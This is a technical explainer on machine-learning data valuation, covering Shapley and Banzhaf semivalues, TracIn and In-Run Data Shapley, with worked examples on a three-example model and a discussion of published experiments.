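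Shapley values satisfy efficiency, meaning that Σ φ_i = U(N), where N is the full training set and the empty set has a utility of zero. Here the scores sum to −0.0625 − 0.0625 + 1.625 = 1.5, the whole utility. When a new example repeats what others already supply, part of its score therefore comes out of theirs.

### Estimating the scores by retraining

Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so exact calculation works only for tiny datasets. Both 2019 papers start from permutation sampling:

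1. Shuffle the training examples.
2. Add them one at a time, train a new model after each addition, and record the change in utility.
3. Repeat with new shuffles, and average the changes for each example.

The average is unbiased but converges slowly. Jia and colleagues give a number of shuffles that is enough to keep the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) below ε with probability 1 − δ:

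(2r²n/ε²) × log(2n/δ)

where r is the range of the utility. For 1,000 examples, a utility between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.1 million shuffles, or 2.1 billion trained models. It is a worst-case bound and people use far fewer in practice, but each shuffle still requires up to n trainings.

Ghorbani and Zou stop each shuffle once the utility comes within a set tolerance of the full data's utility, and count the remaining contributions as zero. They base the tolerance on how much one model's measured performance varies across resampled test sets. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough for exact calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the true values. In larger tests they trained on only the first 25% of each shuffle, and the ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the one from complete shuffles.

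Truncation assumes that the remaining contributions are small, but its stopping rule checks something slightly different. In the three-example model, C alone has the same utility as the full set. A shuffle that starts with C would stop at once and miss contributions of +0.375 and −0.375. (Here the errors cancel over the two orders that start with C.)

Jia and colleagues use group testing to reduce the number of trainings further, so that it grows as n(log n)² instead of n² log n. They train models on random subsets and use each model to compare many pairs of examples at once, since the subsets that contain i but not j show how the scores of i and j differ. By the efficiency property, the scores must add up to the total, so they can be calculated from these differences.

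They also tried using influence functions instead of retraining. The version that needs the least computation estimates only each example's contribution to the full set, which is the leave-one-out effect. On a small dataset of flower measurements, its scores correlated with those of the other methods but did not match the Shapley values.

Another shortcut is to replace the neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training and labels a new point by looking up the most similar training examples. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reviews work that computes Shapley values for such a classifier and uses them in place of the neural network's values.

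The calculation is simple when the classifier looks up a single neighbour. Sort the training examples by distance from the validation point, nearest first, and let r_i be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The utility of a set is the r of its nearest member. Swapping example i for example i + 1 can change the utility only if the set includes none of the i − 1 nearer examples. In a random order, the chance that none of these has arrived yet is 1/i, so

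φ_i = φ_(i+1) + (r_i − r_(i+1))/i

The farthest example contributes only if it is added first, so its score is φ_n = r_n/n. If the three examples, from nearest to farthest, have correct, wrong and correct labels, their scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. Computing these scores requires sorting the examples by distance and going through the list once, with no retraining.

The resulting scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but Wang, Mittal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how closely they match the scores for the original network. Results from Ghorbani and Zou give some reason to doubt that the match is close. They used three types of model to value the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer. The centres' values under a nearest-neighbour classifier had an average rank correlation of only 0.32 with those under logistic regression and 0.42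 with those under a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The values under logistic regression and the random forest had a correlation of 0.52 with each other, so much of the disagreement is not specific to nearest neighbours. The shortcut may also do better when it uses features from a trained network.

### What the average describes

Retraining-based Data Shapley measures an example's average contribution to a learning algorithm, not to one particular model. Wang, Mittal and colleagues consider this a serious limitation. Their variant, In-Run Data Shapley, defines a separate game for each step of one training run.

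The average is also mostly over training sets smaller than the real one. With 1,000 examples, an example can join a set of any size from 0 to 999, and each size gets 0.1% of the weight. The leave-one-out effect, where the example joins all 999 others, therefore gets only 0.1%, while sets with fewer than 500 examples get half. Truncation gives even more emphasis to small sets because it treats the contributions of examples added late as zero.

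For many models, training on a very small set makes little sense. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, note that a linear regression with p input variables has no unique solution with fewer than p examples, and that a language model learns nothing meaningful from a few texts. They suggest padding small sets to a minimum size with uninformative data, such as real inputs with shuffled labels. This makes the utility well defined, but the scores then depend on the choice of minimum size and filler.

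An example's score also depends on the rest of the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) treats an example's Shapley value as random because the other examples are randomly drawn. It defines the distributional Shapley value as the average of this value over datasets of a given size that contain the example.

Averaging over smaller training sets can make wrong labels easier to find. Ghorbani and Zou put wrong labels on some of the training data for three classifiers, then inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. The data were 3,000 emails with 600 wrong labels, 1,000 flower pictures with 100, and 1,000 clothing pictures with 100. Inspecting by Shapley value found the errors with the fewest inspections in all three. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for the flowers, where the classifier was a logistic regression, but were little better than random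 inspection for the other two. One likely reason is that removing one example from a large set barely changes the model, while adding it to a small set can have a measurable effect.

### Do the scores need to add up?

Advocates of Data Shapley often argue that anyone who accepts its axioms must accept the score, because no other score satisfies them. This uniqueness requires four axioms: null player, symmetry, additivity and efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou leave out efficiency and mistakenly claim that the other three determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out effects also satisfy those three, although Ghorbani and Zou say that they do not. In the three-example model these effects are −0.375, −0.375 and 1.5, which are not a multiple of the Shapley values.

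Efficiency is also the hardest axiom to justify for training data. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) gives two objections, following earlier work by Kwon and Zou. First, the utility is usually an accuracy or a loss rather than money, so there is nothing to share out. Second, uses such as finding bad data need only the ranking of the examples, which doubling every score would not change.

The objections are convincing for data cleaning but weaker when a buyer has a fixed payment to divide among data owners, since the shares then have to add up to the payment. Jia and colleagues show that rescaling leave-one-out effects to the right total generally breaks additivity, because the scaling factor depends on the utility. Only Shapley values add up to the right total and also satisfy additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom. Ghorbani and Zou, however, do not propose paying people exactly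 according to their scores.

Without efficiency there are many possible scores. A semivalue is any average of marginal contributions that keeps the other three axioms. Wang and Jia cite a theorem from 1981 on the form that it must take:

φ_i = Σ over k from 0 to n − 1 of p_k × (average marginal contribution of i to sets of size k)

The weights p_k add up to 1 and are the same for every example. Shapley values use p_k = 1/n. Leave-one-out effects put all the weight on k = n − 1. The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the 1960s, gives every subset the same weight, so sizes with more subsets get more total weight. Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley is a family of semivalues with two adjustable parameters. Beta(4, 1) gives more weight to small sets, Beta(1, 4) gives more to large ones, and Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value.

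In the three-example model, A's average contribution is 0 to the empty set, 0.1875 to sets of one and −0.375 to the set of two. The choice of weights therefore decides whether A seems to help or harm:

| Semivalue | Weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | A (or B) | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.667, 0.267, 0.067 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 1.65 |
| Shapley | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.0625 | 1.625 | 1.5 |
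| Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 1.6875 | 1.6875 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.067, 0.267, 0.667 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | −0.375 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The three remaining axioms do not determine which row is right. Choosing a row requires another criterion, such as the size of the training sets that matter to the user or the reliability of the estimates.

### Noisy training and Data Banzhaf

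Wang and Jia prioritize reliability. They computed scores for CIFAR-10 photographs in five runs, changing only the random seed for training the network. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. With either of the first two methods, a ranking from one run was almost no help in predicting the ranking from another.

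Small scores make the problem worse. Shapley values sum to the total utility (the efficiency property), so if 1,000 examples have a total utility below 1, their average value is below 0.001. A neural network's accuracy can easily vary by more than that between random seeds.

To compare semivalues in theory, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. Take two examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ, in the same direction, at every set size. The safety margin is the smallest error in the utilities that can reverse the ranking of some such pair, where the size of the error is the square root of the summed squared errors over all 2ⁿ subsets. The margins are:

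- leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley: τ(n − 1) / √(Σ over k from 0 to n − 2 of 1/C(n − 2, k))
- Banzhaf: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)

For 20 examples, these come to τ, about 13τ and 512τ. No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Shapley values have a smaller margin because they give a lot of weight to the few subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full, so errors in those subsets have the largest effect, whereas Banzhaf values weight all subsets equally.

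The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples, but the total error grows too. With 20 examples, an error of e in every subset's utility gives a total error of 1,024e. The Banzhaf margin therefore allows an error of τ/2 per subset, and the Shapley margin allows about 0.013τ. These guarantees cover the worst possible pattern of errors. Random errors partly cancel, so a ranking often stays the same even when they are much larger.

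Banzhaf values also take less computation to estimate, because every trained model contributes to every example's score. Each model is trained on a random subset that includes each example with probability ½. The score of i is the average utility of the subsets with i minus the average utility of those without it. In the three-example model, the four subsets with A and the four without it both have an average utility of 0.84375, so A scores 0. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that can be written as such a difference between two averages.

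Some of the stability may come from this reuse of models. If the noise in each trained model is independent, permutation sampling with the same number of trainings gives scores about √(n/2) times as noisy for n training examples, or about 22 times for 1,000 examples.

Stable scores did not always find more errors. Wang and Jia put wrong labels on 10% of the data in 13 classification datasets, then flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest scores. Banzhaf values did best on six datasets, Shapley values on three, Beta(4, 1) on three and leave-one-out effects on one. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the examples flagged by Banzhaf values had wrong labels, compared with 15% for Shapley values and an expected 10% for random choice. On the Wind dataset, Banzhaf values scored 36% and Shapley values 57%. The paper reports that Data Banzhaf performed best overall, but these results show only that it often helps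 when training is noisy and that the best semivalue varies with the dataset.

Switching to Banzhaf values also changes what the score measures. With 1,000 examples, about 95% of the weight falls on sets containing 468 to 531 of the other examples. The score therefore describes an example's contribution to a training set about half the real size, which may not be what the user wants to know.

### Copies, owners and groups

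If the training set were only A and C, A's Shapley value would be +0.1875, since the one zero corrects C's overshoot. Adding B, a copy of A, lowers A's value to −0.0625 and gives the two a combined value of −0.125, so in this case copying hurts whoever supplied A.

An owner can raise their total Shapley value by adding redundant copies of a document. Suppose the utility is 1 if the training set contains a certain fact and 0 if it does not, and two owners each have one document that states it. Each document has a Shapley value of ½. If the first owner adds a copy, each of the three documents has a value of ⅓, so the first owner's total rises to ⅔ and the second owner's falls to ⅓, even though the model has learned nothing new. This follows from symmetry, which requires the three documents to score the same, and efficiency, which requires their scores to add up to 1.

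Banzhaf values remove the incentive in this example. Each of the three documents scores ¼, so the first owner's total stays at ½, while the second owner's falls from ½ to ¼. Lee and colleagues cite a more general result of this kind for utilities with diminishing returns, but they point out that it does not stop someone from contributing only copies. If a newcomer copies the only document, the newcomer and the original owner each score ½.

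Data owners usually supply many examples each, so one can treat each owner as a single player and apply the ordinary Shapley formula, which needs far fewer training runs than valuing every example separately. Ghorbani and Zou did this with the 22 health centres and found that the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suggest this was because its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly.

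When each owner counts as one player, an owner can raise their pay by splitting their data among several companies. Suppose s units of similar data have a utility of 1 − 2⁻ˢ, and two owners have two units each. The total utility is 0.9375, so each owner gets about 0.469. If the second owner divides the data equally between two companies, there are three players. The two companies together get 0.5, and the first owner gets 0.4375. The second owner gains because one of the two companies often comes early in the orderings, when data is scarce and a single unit adds a lot.

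Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total when the average utility U(s) of s examples satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

In machine learning, returns often diminish quickly at first and then more slowly, but not always. In the three-example model, an owner of both A and B gets 0 as one player and −0.125 after splitting into two.

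Lee and colleagues also tested the attack on an image generator they had trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. For Google and Sprite, they then split each brand's 30 images into groups of 20 and 10. Both brands' royalty shares rose, and each received a larger share than Vodafone for images the generator made when asked for a Vodafone logo.

To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other examples are grouped. They also restate the null player and symmetry axioms in terms of a group's individual members. The only rule that then satisfies all five axioms adds up the members' individual Shapley values. With this rule, the royalty shares stayed stable when the brands split their data.

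The choice of groups also affects which kinds of data appear most valuable. Lee and colleagues used a dataset of 442 diabetes patients and grouped the training data in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. When they treated each group as a single player, each of the three age bands ranked as the most valuable under at least one grouping. When they added up individual values instead, the youngest band always ranked first. This casts doubt on findings such as one by Ghorbani and Zou, who split hospital patients into 146 demographic groups and found that older patients' data was worth more than younger patients'. A different grouping of the same patients might have changed the order.

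Faithfulness does not stop an owner from gaining by duplicating a document, as in the example above, because a group's value is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Removing exact duplicates beforehand helps, but Lee and colleagues say that defending against both copying and splitting, for any utility function, is an open problem.

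## First-order scores: crediting each training step with the loss it changed

Unlike Shapley values computed by retraining, first-order training-dynamics scores need only the actual training run. Each step in that run accounts for part of the total change in validation loss. The scores divide each step's part among the examples used in that step, then add up each example's shares over the run.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced the standard version, TracIn.

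### From a change in loss to a dot product

Suppose that SGD uses a single example at each step. The whole change in validation loss at that step then belongs to that example, and its ideal score is

ideal score of i = Σ over the steps that use i of [V(θ(t)) − V(θ(t+1))]

When we add up the scores of all the examples, the intermediate losses cancel and only the total fall V(θ(0)) − V(θ(T)) remains.

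Suppose the three-example model starts at θ = 0 and trains for one pass in the order C, A, B, with a learning rate of 0.5. The step on C moves θ to 1.5 and cuts the validation loss from 2 to 0.125, so C scores +1.875. The step on A moves θ back to 0.75 and scores −0.656, and the step on B moves it to 0.375 and scores −0.539. The scores sum to 0.680, the total drop in validation loss. A and B are identical but score differently because A came first. In the order A, B, C, they would both score 0, since neither would move θ away from 0. The ideal score therefore describes a single run and can change if the same data is used in a different order.

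In practice SGD uses batches, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. Garima and colleagues see no obvious way to divide a batch's change in loss among its members. They get around this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the validation loss as a straight line over the length of one step:

V(θ(t+1)) ≈ V(θ(t)) + ∇V(θ(t)) · (θ(t+1) − θ(t))

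SGD moves the parameters by −η(t) times the sum of the batch's gradients. Substituting this gives

V(θ(t)) − V(θ(t+1)) ≈ η(t) × Σ over i in the batch of ∇V(θ(t)) · ∇ℓ_i(θ(t))

The right side has a separate term for each example, so the approximation itself supplies the division. Adding up an example's terms gives its score:

TracIn score of i = Σ over the steps that use i of η(t) × ∇V(θ(t)) · ∇ℓ_i(θ(t))

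The dot product is positive when the training and validation gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers the training example's loss also lowers the validation loss. If SGD averages the batch's gradients instead of adding them, each term is also divided by the batch size. TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume training has converged.

The approximation leaves out curvature, so its error grows with the square of the learning rate. For the step on C above, the formula gives 0.5 × (−2) × (−3) = 3, but the loss actually falls by 1.875. At a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives 0.3 and the loss falls by 0.289.

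Garima and colleagues tested the approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the terms add up to roughly the right total for each batch. It doesn't show whether each example's share is right or what the model would have been like without that example. An update also changes where every later step starts, and TracIn leaves out that effect.

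### Two steps in the three-example model

Now suppose training starts at θ = 0 and uses all three examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.5 on the average gradient. Each example's gradient is then multiplied by 0.5/3 = 1/6. The first step moves θ to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75.

| Step | θ before the step | Validation gradient | A (or B) | C | Sum of all three | True fall in loss |
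|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Total | | | −0.125 | 1.625 | 1.375 | 1.219 |

The scores sum to more than the true fall because the validation loss flattens as θ approaches 2, which a straight line ignores. (C also had a Shapley value of 1.625 under retraining, but the match is a coincidence. A's Shapley value was −0.0625.)

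### Credits that grow after convergence

If training continues at the same learning rate, θ approaches 1 and then stays there. The scores do not settle:

| Steps | θ | A (or B) | C | Sum of all three | True fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | −0.125 | 1.625 | 1.375 | 1.219 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −1.444 | 4.555 | 1.666 | 1.499 |
| 100 | 1.000 | −16.444 | 34.556 | 1.667 | 1.500 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | −166.444 | 334.556 | 1.667 | 1.500 |

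At θ = 1 the three training gradients (1, 1 and −2) add up to zero, so the model stops changing, but each gradient still has a nonzero dot product with the validation gradient. Every further step therefore lowers the credit of A and B by 1/6 each and raises the credit of C by 1/3. The same thing happens in any model that converges without fitting each example perfectly. The individual credits grow in magnitude in proportion to the number of steps, while their sum stays bounded because the gradients cancel.

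The size of a TracIn score therefore depends on when training stopped. Training this model for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 gives practically the same model, but the scores are about twice as large. It therefore makes little sense to compare scores between runs of different lengths. It also makes little sense to read C's 334.556 as an amount of loss, since the total loss was only 2 at the start.

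The growth can be limited by a learning rate that shrinks fast enough for its sum over all steps to be finite, or by a model that fits every training example so well that the gradient for each one vanishes. Large networks often come close to such a fit, and Garima and colleagues note that steps after convergence add little to their scores because the gradients are tiny. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions. Records of those actions were scored separately for each round of training, and as learning neared convergence, most scores settled near zero and were dominated by noise. A language model that sees each document once also avoids this form of the problem, since each document gets credit for only one step.

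### The checkpoint version

TracIn in its full form requires gradients for each training example at the exact parameters where SGD used it. Someone who wants to explain a new prediction after training would have to replay the whole run. Garima and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper version, TracInCP, which uses a few checkpoints, meaning copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracInCP score of i = Σ over checkpoints k of η(k) × ∇V(θ(k)) · ∇ℓ_i(θ(k))

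The checkpoint approximation assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate is constant over that interval. It then replaces the gradients at each visit with those from the next checkpoint.

Those gradients can differ a lot from the ones at the time of the visit. Suppose we save θ after each of the two steps above, at 0.5 and 0.75. With the same multiplier of 1/6, TracInCP gives −0.281 for A and for B and 1.094 for C. The sum is 0.531, less than half of the true fall in loss of 1.219. If we save only the final θ and count it for both steps, the sum drops to 0.313. Both sums are too low because most of the improvement came from the first step, and neither set of checkpoints includes the point where that step began.

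The choice of checkpoints also mattered in real networks. For the digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with full TracIn than scores from the final checkpoint did. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were also more informative than the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints. In a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, scores from the 30th checkpoint highlighted mislabelled deer and frogs, and scores from the 150th highlighted mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

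TracInCP also changes the meaning of the score, which now estimates what an example would have contributed if training had visited it at each checkpoint. One can therefore compute it even for examples outside the training set. The score does not depend on the order in which a particular run visited the data, so identical examples always score the same. Garima and colleagues regard this as an improvement in one sense, because another run would use another order, but it loses information for someone who wants to explain one particular run.

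### Scores from the last layer only

Storing and comparing gradients for a large network takes a lot of memory and computation, so many implementations use only the parameters of the last layer. Garima and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, after giving wrong labels to 10% of the images. They ranked all the images by self-influence, which is an example's score for its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking included more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, also restricted to the last layer.

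This test is fairly easy to pass. An example's dot product with itself is the squared length of its gradient, which is never negative, so self-influence mostly measures how badly the network fitted the example at the checkpoints. The choice of layer may matter more for dot products between different examples, which can be positive or negative.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) describe a "cancellation effect" in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. Some parameters receive large gradients from nearly every example, but these gradients point in opposing directions and mostly cancel. The parameters barely move, yet each example gets a large positive or negative credit through them. The three-example model after convergence is an extreme case, since its only parameter has stopped moving while the credits continue to grow. To measure the effect, Yeh and colleagues add up the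 lengths of the individual examples' contributions to the updates of a set of weights, then divide the total by the distance the weights moved.

They trained a small network to sort news articles by topic. Its 102 bias parameters, the constants that it adds whatever the input, had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the other weights. They then left out the biases and computed TracIn from different layers. For each layer they removed the examples that scored as most helpful or most harmful to a test article, retrained, and measured the change in the network's output for the correct topic. Good scores should give a negative number when helpful examples go and a positive one when harmful examples go:

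| Layer | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

With last-layer scores, removing the supposedly harmful examples made the predictions worse. Yeh and colleagues recommend using the first layer, the word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The gradients there still depend on the whole network because they pass back through every later layer. The table gives a good reason to avoid the last layer in this network, but little reason to use the first layer alone rather than all the layers, except that it needs less computation. Yeh and colleagues limit their finding to networks trained as a whole to classify, and say it may not hold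 for models that generate text.

The evidence that cancellation explains this result is weaker than the evidence for the result itself. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that, in language models, the cancellation ratio for a whole layer can hide individual weights with much stronger cancellation. It also gives a counterexample in which including weights with high cancellation improves the scores. The ratio is therefore unreliable for choosing which layer to use.

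### In-Run Data Shapley: a separate game for each step

Wang, Mittal and colleagues return to the question that Garima and colleagues set aside, which is how to divide a batch's true change in loss among its members. This is the kind of problem that Shapley values solve. In-Run Data Shapley treats every training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch. If a subset S of the batch had made the update alone, the utility would have been

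U_t(S) = V(θ(t)) − V(θ(t) − η(t) × Σ over i in S of ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)))

The starting point θ(t) is always the one from the actual run. Examples outside the batch are null players and score zero. The utility for the whole run is the sum of the step utilities, and by the linearity axiom an example's Shapley value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the separate steps. The efficiency axiom makes the scores at each step add up to that step's fall in loss, so over the run they add up to the total fall. (Wang and colleagues write the utility as the new loss minus the old one, but treat positive scores as helpful when they discuss results. The formulas here use the old loss minus the new one.)

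The definition needs no retraining, but a subset's combined utility is not the utility you would get by training on that subset alone. In the two-step run, A and B together have a utility of 0 at the first step. The second step starts at θ = 0.5, where their update would move θ back to 0.333 and raise the loss by 0.264, so their in-run utility is −0.264. If A and B were the only training data, θ would stay at 0 and their utility would be 0. The in-run utility is lower because it counts A and B as undoing progress that C made, and C is absent when training on A and B alone.

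Computing these Shapley values exactly would require the validation loss for every subset of every batch. A Taylor expansion avoids this. To first order,

U_t(S) ≈ η(t) × Σ over i in S of ∇V(θ(t)) · ∇ℓ_i(θ(t))

Adding example i to any subset raises this sum by the same amount, η(t) × ∇V · ∇ℓ_i. The example's Shapley value for the step is the average of these increases and therefore equals that amount. Summing over the steps gives the TracIn formula, so first-order In-Run Data Shapley is the same score as TracIn computed at every step.

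(Wang and colleagues call this score "TracIN-Ideal", whereas Garima and colleagues reserve the word "ideal" for the true change in loss from single-example steps.)

The proof gives TracIn a rather weak justification from game theory, because when examples do not interact, all semivalues, including leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, assign a given example the same score. Shapley's axioms affect the scores only when the approximation includes interactions.

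### The second-order term

To include them, keep the next term of the expansion. Write g_i for the gradient on example i and H_V for the Hessian of the validation loss, both at θ(t). (Influence functions use the Hessian of the training loss instead, and invert it.) Then

U_t(S) ≈ η × ∇V · Σ g_i − (η²/2) × (Σ g_i)ᵀ H_V (Σ g_i)

with all sums over the examples in S. If i joins a subset S, the utility changes by

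η × ∇V · g_i − (η²/2) × g_iᵀ H_V g_i − η² × g_iᵀ H_V (Σ over j in S of g_j)

Only the last term depends on who is already there. In a random order, each other example arrives before i half of the time, so on average this term includes half of each other gradient. Combining it with the middle term gives the Shapley value for the step:

η × ∇V · g_i − (η²/2) × g_iᵀ H_V (Σ over all j in the batch of g_j)

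The correction lowers an example's score when its gradient and the batch's total gradient push the model the same way along a direction where the validation loss curves upwards. Wang and colleagues point out that near copies of an example therefore each get less credit when a batch contains many of them.

In the three-example model the validation loss is exactly quadratic, so this formula is exact too. Over the two steps it changes the scores as follows:

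| | A (or B) | C | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | −0.125 | 1.625 | 1.375 |
| Second order | −0.115 | 1.448 | 1.219 |

C loses credit because it moves the parameters in the same direction as the batch. A and B gain a little credit because they move the parameters in the opposite direction at the second step. The scores now sum to the actual fall in loss.

The credits keep growing after convergence even with the correction, because the interaction term is zero once the batch's gradients sum to zero. After 1,000 steps, A and B have −166.417 each and C has 334.333, and the three still sum to exactly 1.5. Since these are the exact Shapley values of the step games, the growth comes from adding up separate steps, not from approximation error.

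### Computing the scores during training

Training software normally computes one combined gradient for a batch. Computing a separate gradient for each example is much slower, and storing all those gradients takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems with a technique they call the ghost dot-product.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes gradients, finds how the loss changes with the layer's output. Call this list of numbers b. The gradient for the weights contains every product of an entry of a with an entry of b. For two examples, the dot product of these two large gradients factors into two small ones:

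gradient 1 · gradient 2 = (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

For example, let a₁ = (1, 2), b₁ = (3, 1), a₂ = (2, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1). The first gradient has entries 3, 1, 6 and 2, and the second has 2, 2, 0 and 0, so their dot product is 8. The shortcut gives (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂) = 2 × 4 = 8 without forming either gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut replaces a million multiplications with about 2,000.

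Garima and colleagues had already used this identity to speed up TracIn. Wang and colleagues use it during training. They add the validation example to the training batch and run one backward pass, which produces a and b for every example at once. They compute the dot products in each layer and sum them across layers, then leave the validation example out of the update. Text is more complicated, because a layer processes many tokens per example and the shortcut requires comparing every pair of positions. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the shortcut saves memory only in layers with more than about 2.1 million weights. In smaller layers it is better to form the gradients, which still takes only one backward pass.

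The second-order score needs the product of H_V with the batch's total gradient. This vector is the same for every example in the batch, so one additional backward pass suffices. On a single graphics processor, the small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) trained at these speeds:

| Method | Training examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order scores, ghost method | 70.5 |
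| Second-order scores, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order scores, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order scores, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order scores thus slow training by about 7%, and second-order scores roughly halve its speed. Wang and colleagues claim that their method is more than 30 times faster than computing gradients separately, but by these figures it is 17 times faster for first-order scores and 19 times faster for second-order scores.

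### Experiments on the Pile

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. The version they published at ICLR in 2025 adds experiments on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, to the GPT-2 experiments in their earlier draft.

To check the approximation, Wang and colleagues took one GPT-2 training step with a batch of 16 and estimated the step's true Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the first-order scores had a typical error of about 0.0003. At 0.0006, the error was 0.0012 and the rank correlation with the true values was 0.99. At 0.005, far above normal rates for pretraining, the rank correlation fell to 0.79. They also compared the predicted loss changes for whole updates with the real ones. In the earlier draft, they reported relative errors below 10% for the first-order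 prediction and below 4% with the second-order term added. In the ICLR version, they reported a rank correlation above 0.94 for the first-order prediction and no notable improvement from the second-order term. At normal learning rates, the first-order score, which needs less compute, seems sufficient, at least for ranking.

#### Paraphrases

In another test, they took a text from the training data and had GPT-4 write versions of it at increasing distances from the original. With each version as the validation example, they ranked about 320,000 training texts by score and recorded the rank of the original. BM25, a standard search method that compares only words, served as a baseline. The average ranks over three sets of texts were:

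| Validation text | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In one set, the original described a band recruiting new musicians, and the text on a similar topic was a story about a violinist discovering jazz. In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions both ranked the original in the top 0.1%, while word matching missed the connection. In-Run Data Shapley ranked it higher, but three sets of texts are too few to establish a difference between the two methods.

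Wang and colleagues argue from these results that some data owners deserve royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The ranks give limited support for this. The original text scored higher than almost all the others, but more than a hundred scored higher than it did, and ranks don't measure how much of the loss reduction came from that text.

Another test measured whether the 1,000 highest-scoring texts came from the same domain of the Pile as the validation text. BM25 beat both versions of In-Run Data Shapley in 11 of 16 domains, including legal opinions and biomedical papers. A text can help a model with material from another domain, so this test measures relevance better than contribution.

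#### Negative scores and filtering

The best-known result concerns data quality. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps and scored the texts it saw against the Pile's validation set. About 16% had negative second-order scores, although the Pile's creators had already filtered the collection several times. The lowest-scoring texts included long strings of meaningless numbers and symbols, and many of the biomedical documents contained only blank space. Other texts with negative scores looked normal. Wang and colleagues think these probably differed too much from the validation data.

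Wang and colleagues then removed every text with a negative score and trained a new model. With either first-order or second-order scores, it reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering by influence functions helped slightly less. The pattern was similar for Pythia-410M, whose test loss fell faster after filtering, but they give no percentage.

The retraining lasted 10,000 steps, so the result measures speed early in training, not whether the final model would be better. The saving also excludes the 20,000 steps that produced the scores. Filtering would save compute overall only if people reused the cleaned data, or if scores from a small model worked for a much larger one.

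In-Run Data Shapley measures an example's contribution to one training run, but filtering requires predicting the example's effect on a different run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging data quality calls for scores that do not depend on a particular run. The filtering worked, which is evidence that some of the scores carry over, perhaps because blank pages are useless in any run.

The scores also varied a lot within the run. For a mathematical validation text, general web pages helped during the first few steps, then their scores turned negative and later moved towards zero. Scientific papers from arXiv, which hosts a lot of mathematics, contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest. Average scores shrank in every domain as training went on, so a text that arrives late may score low simply because the model has less left to learn.

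### Validation data and the Adam optimiser

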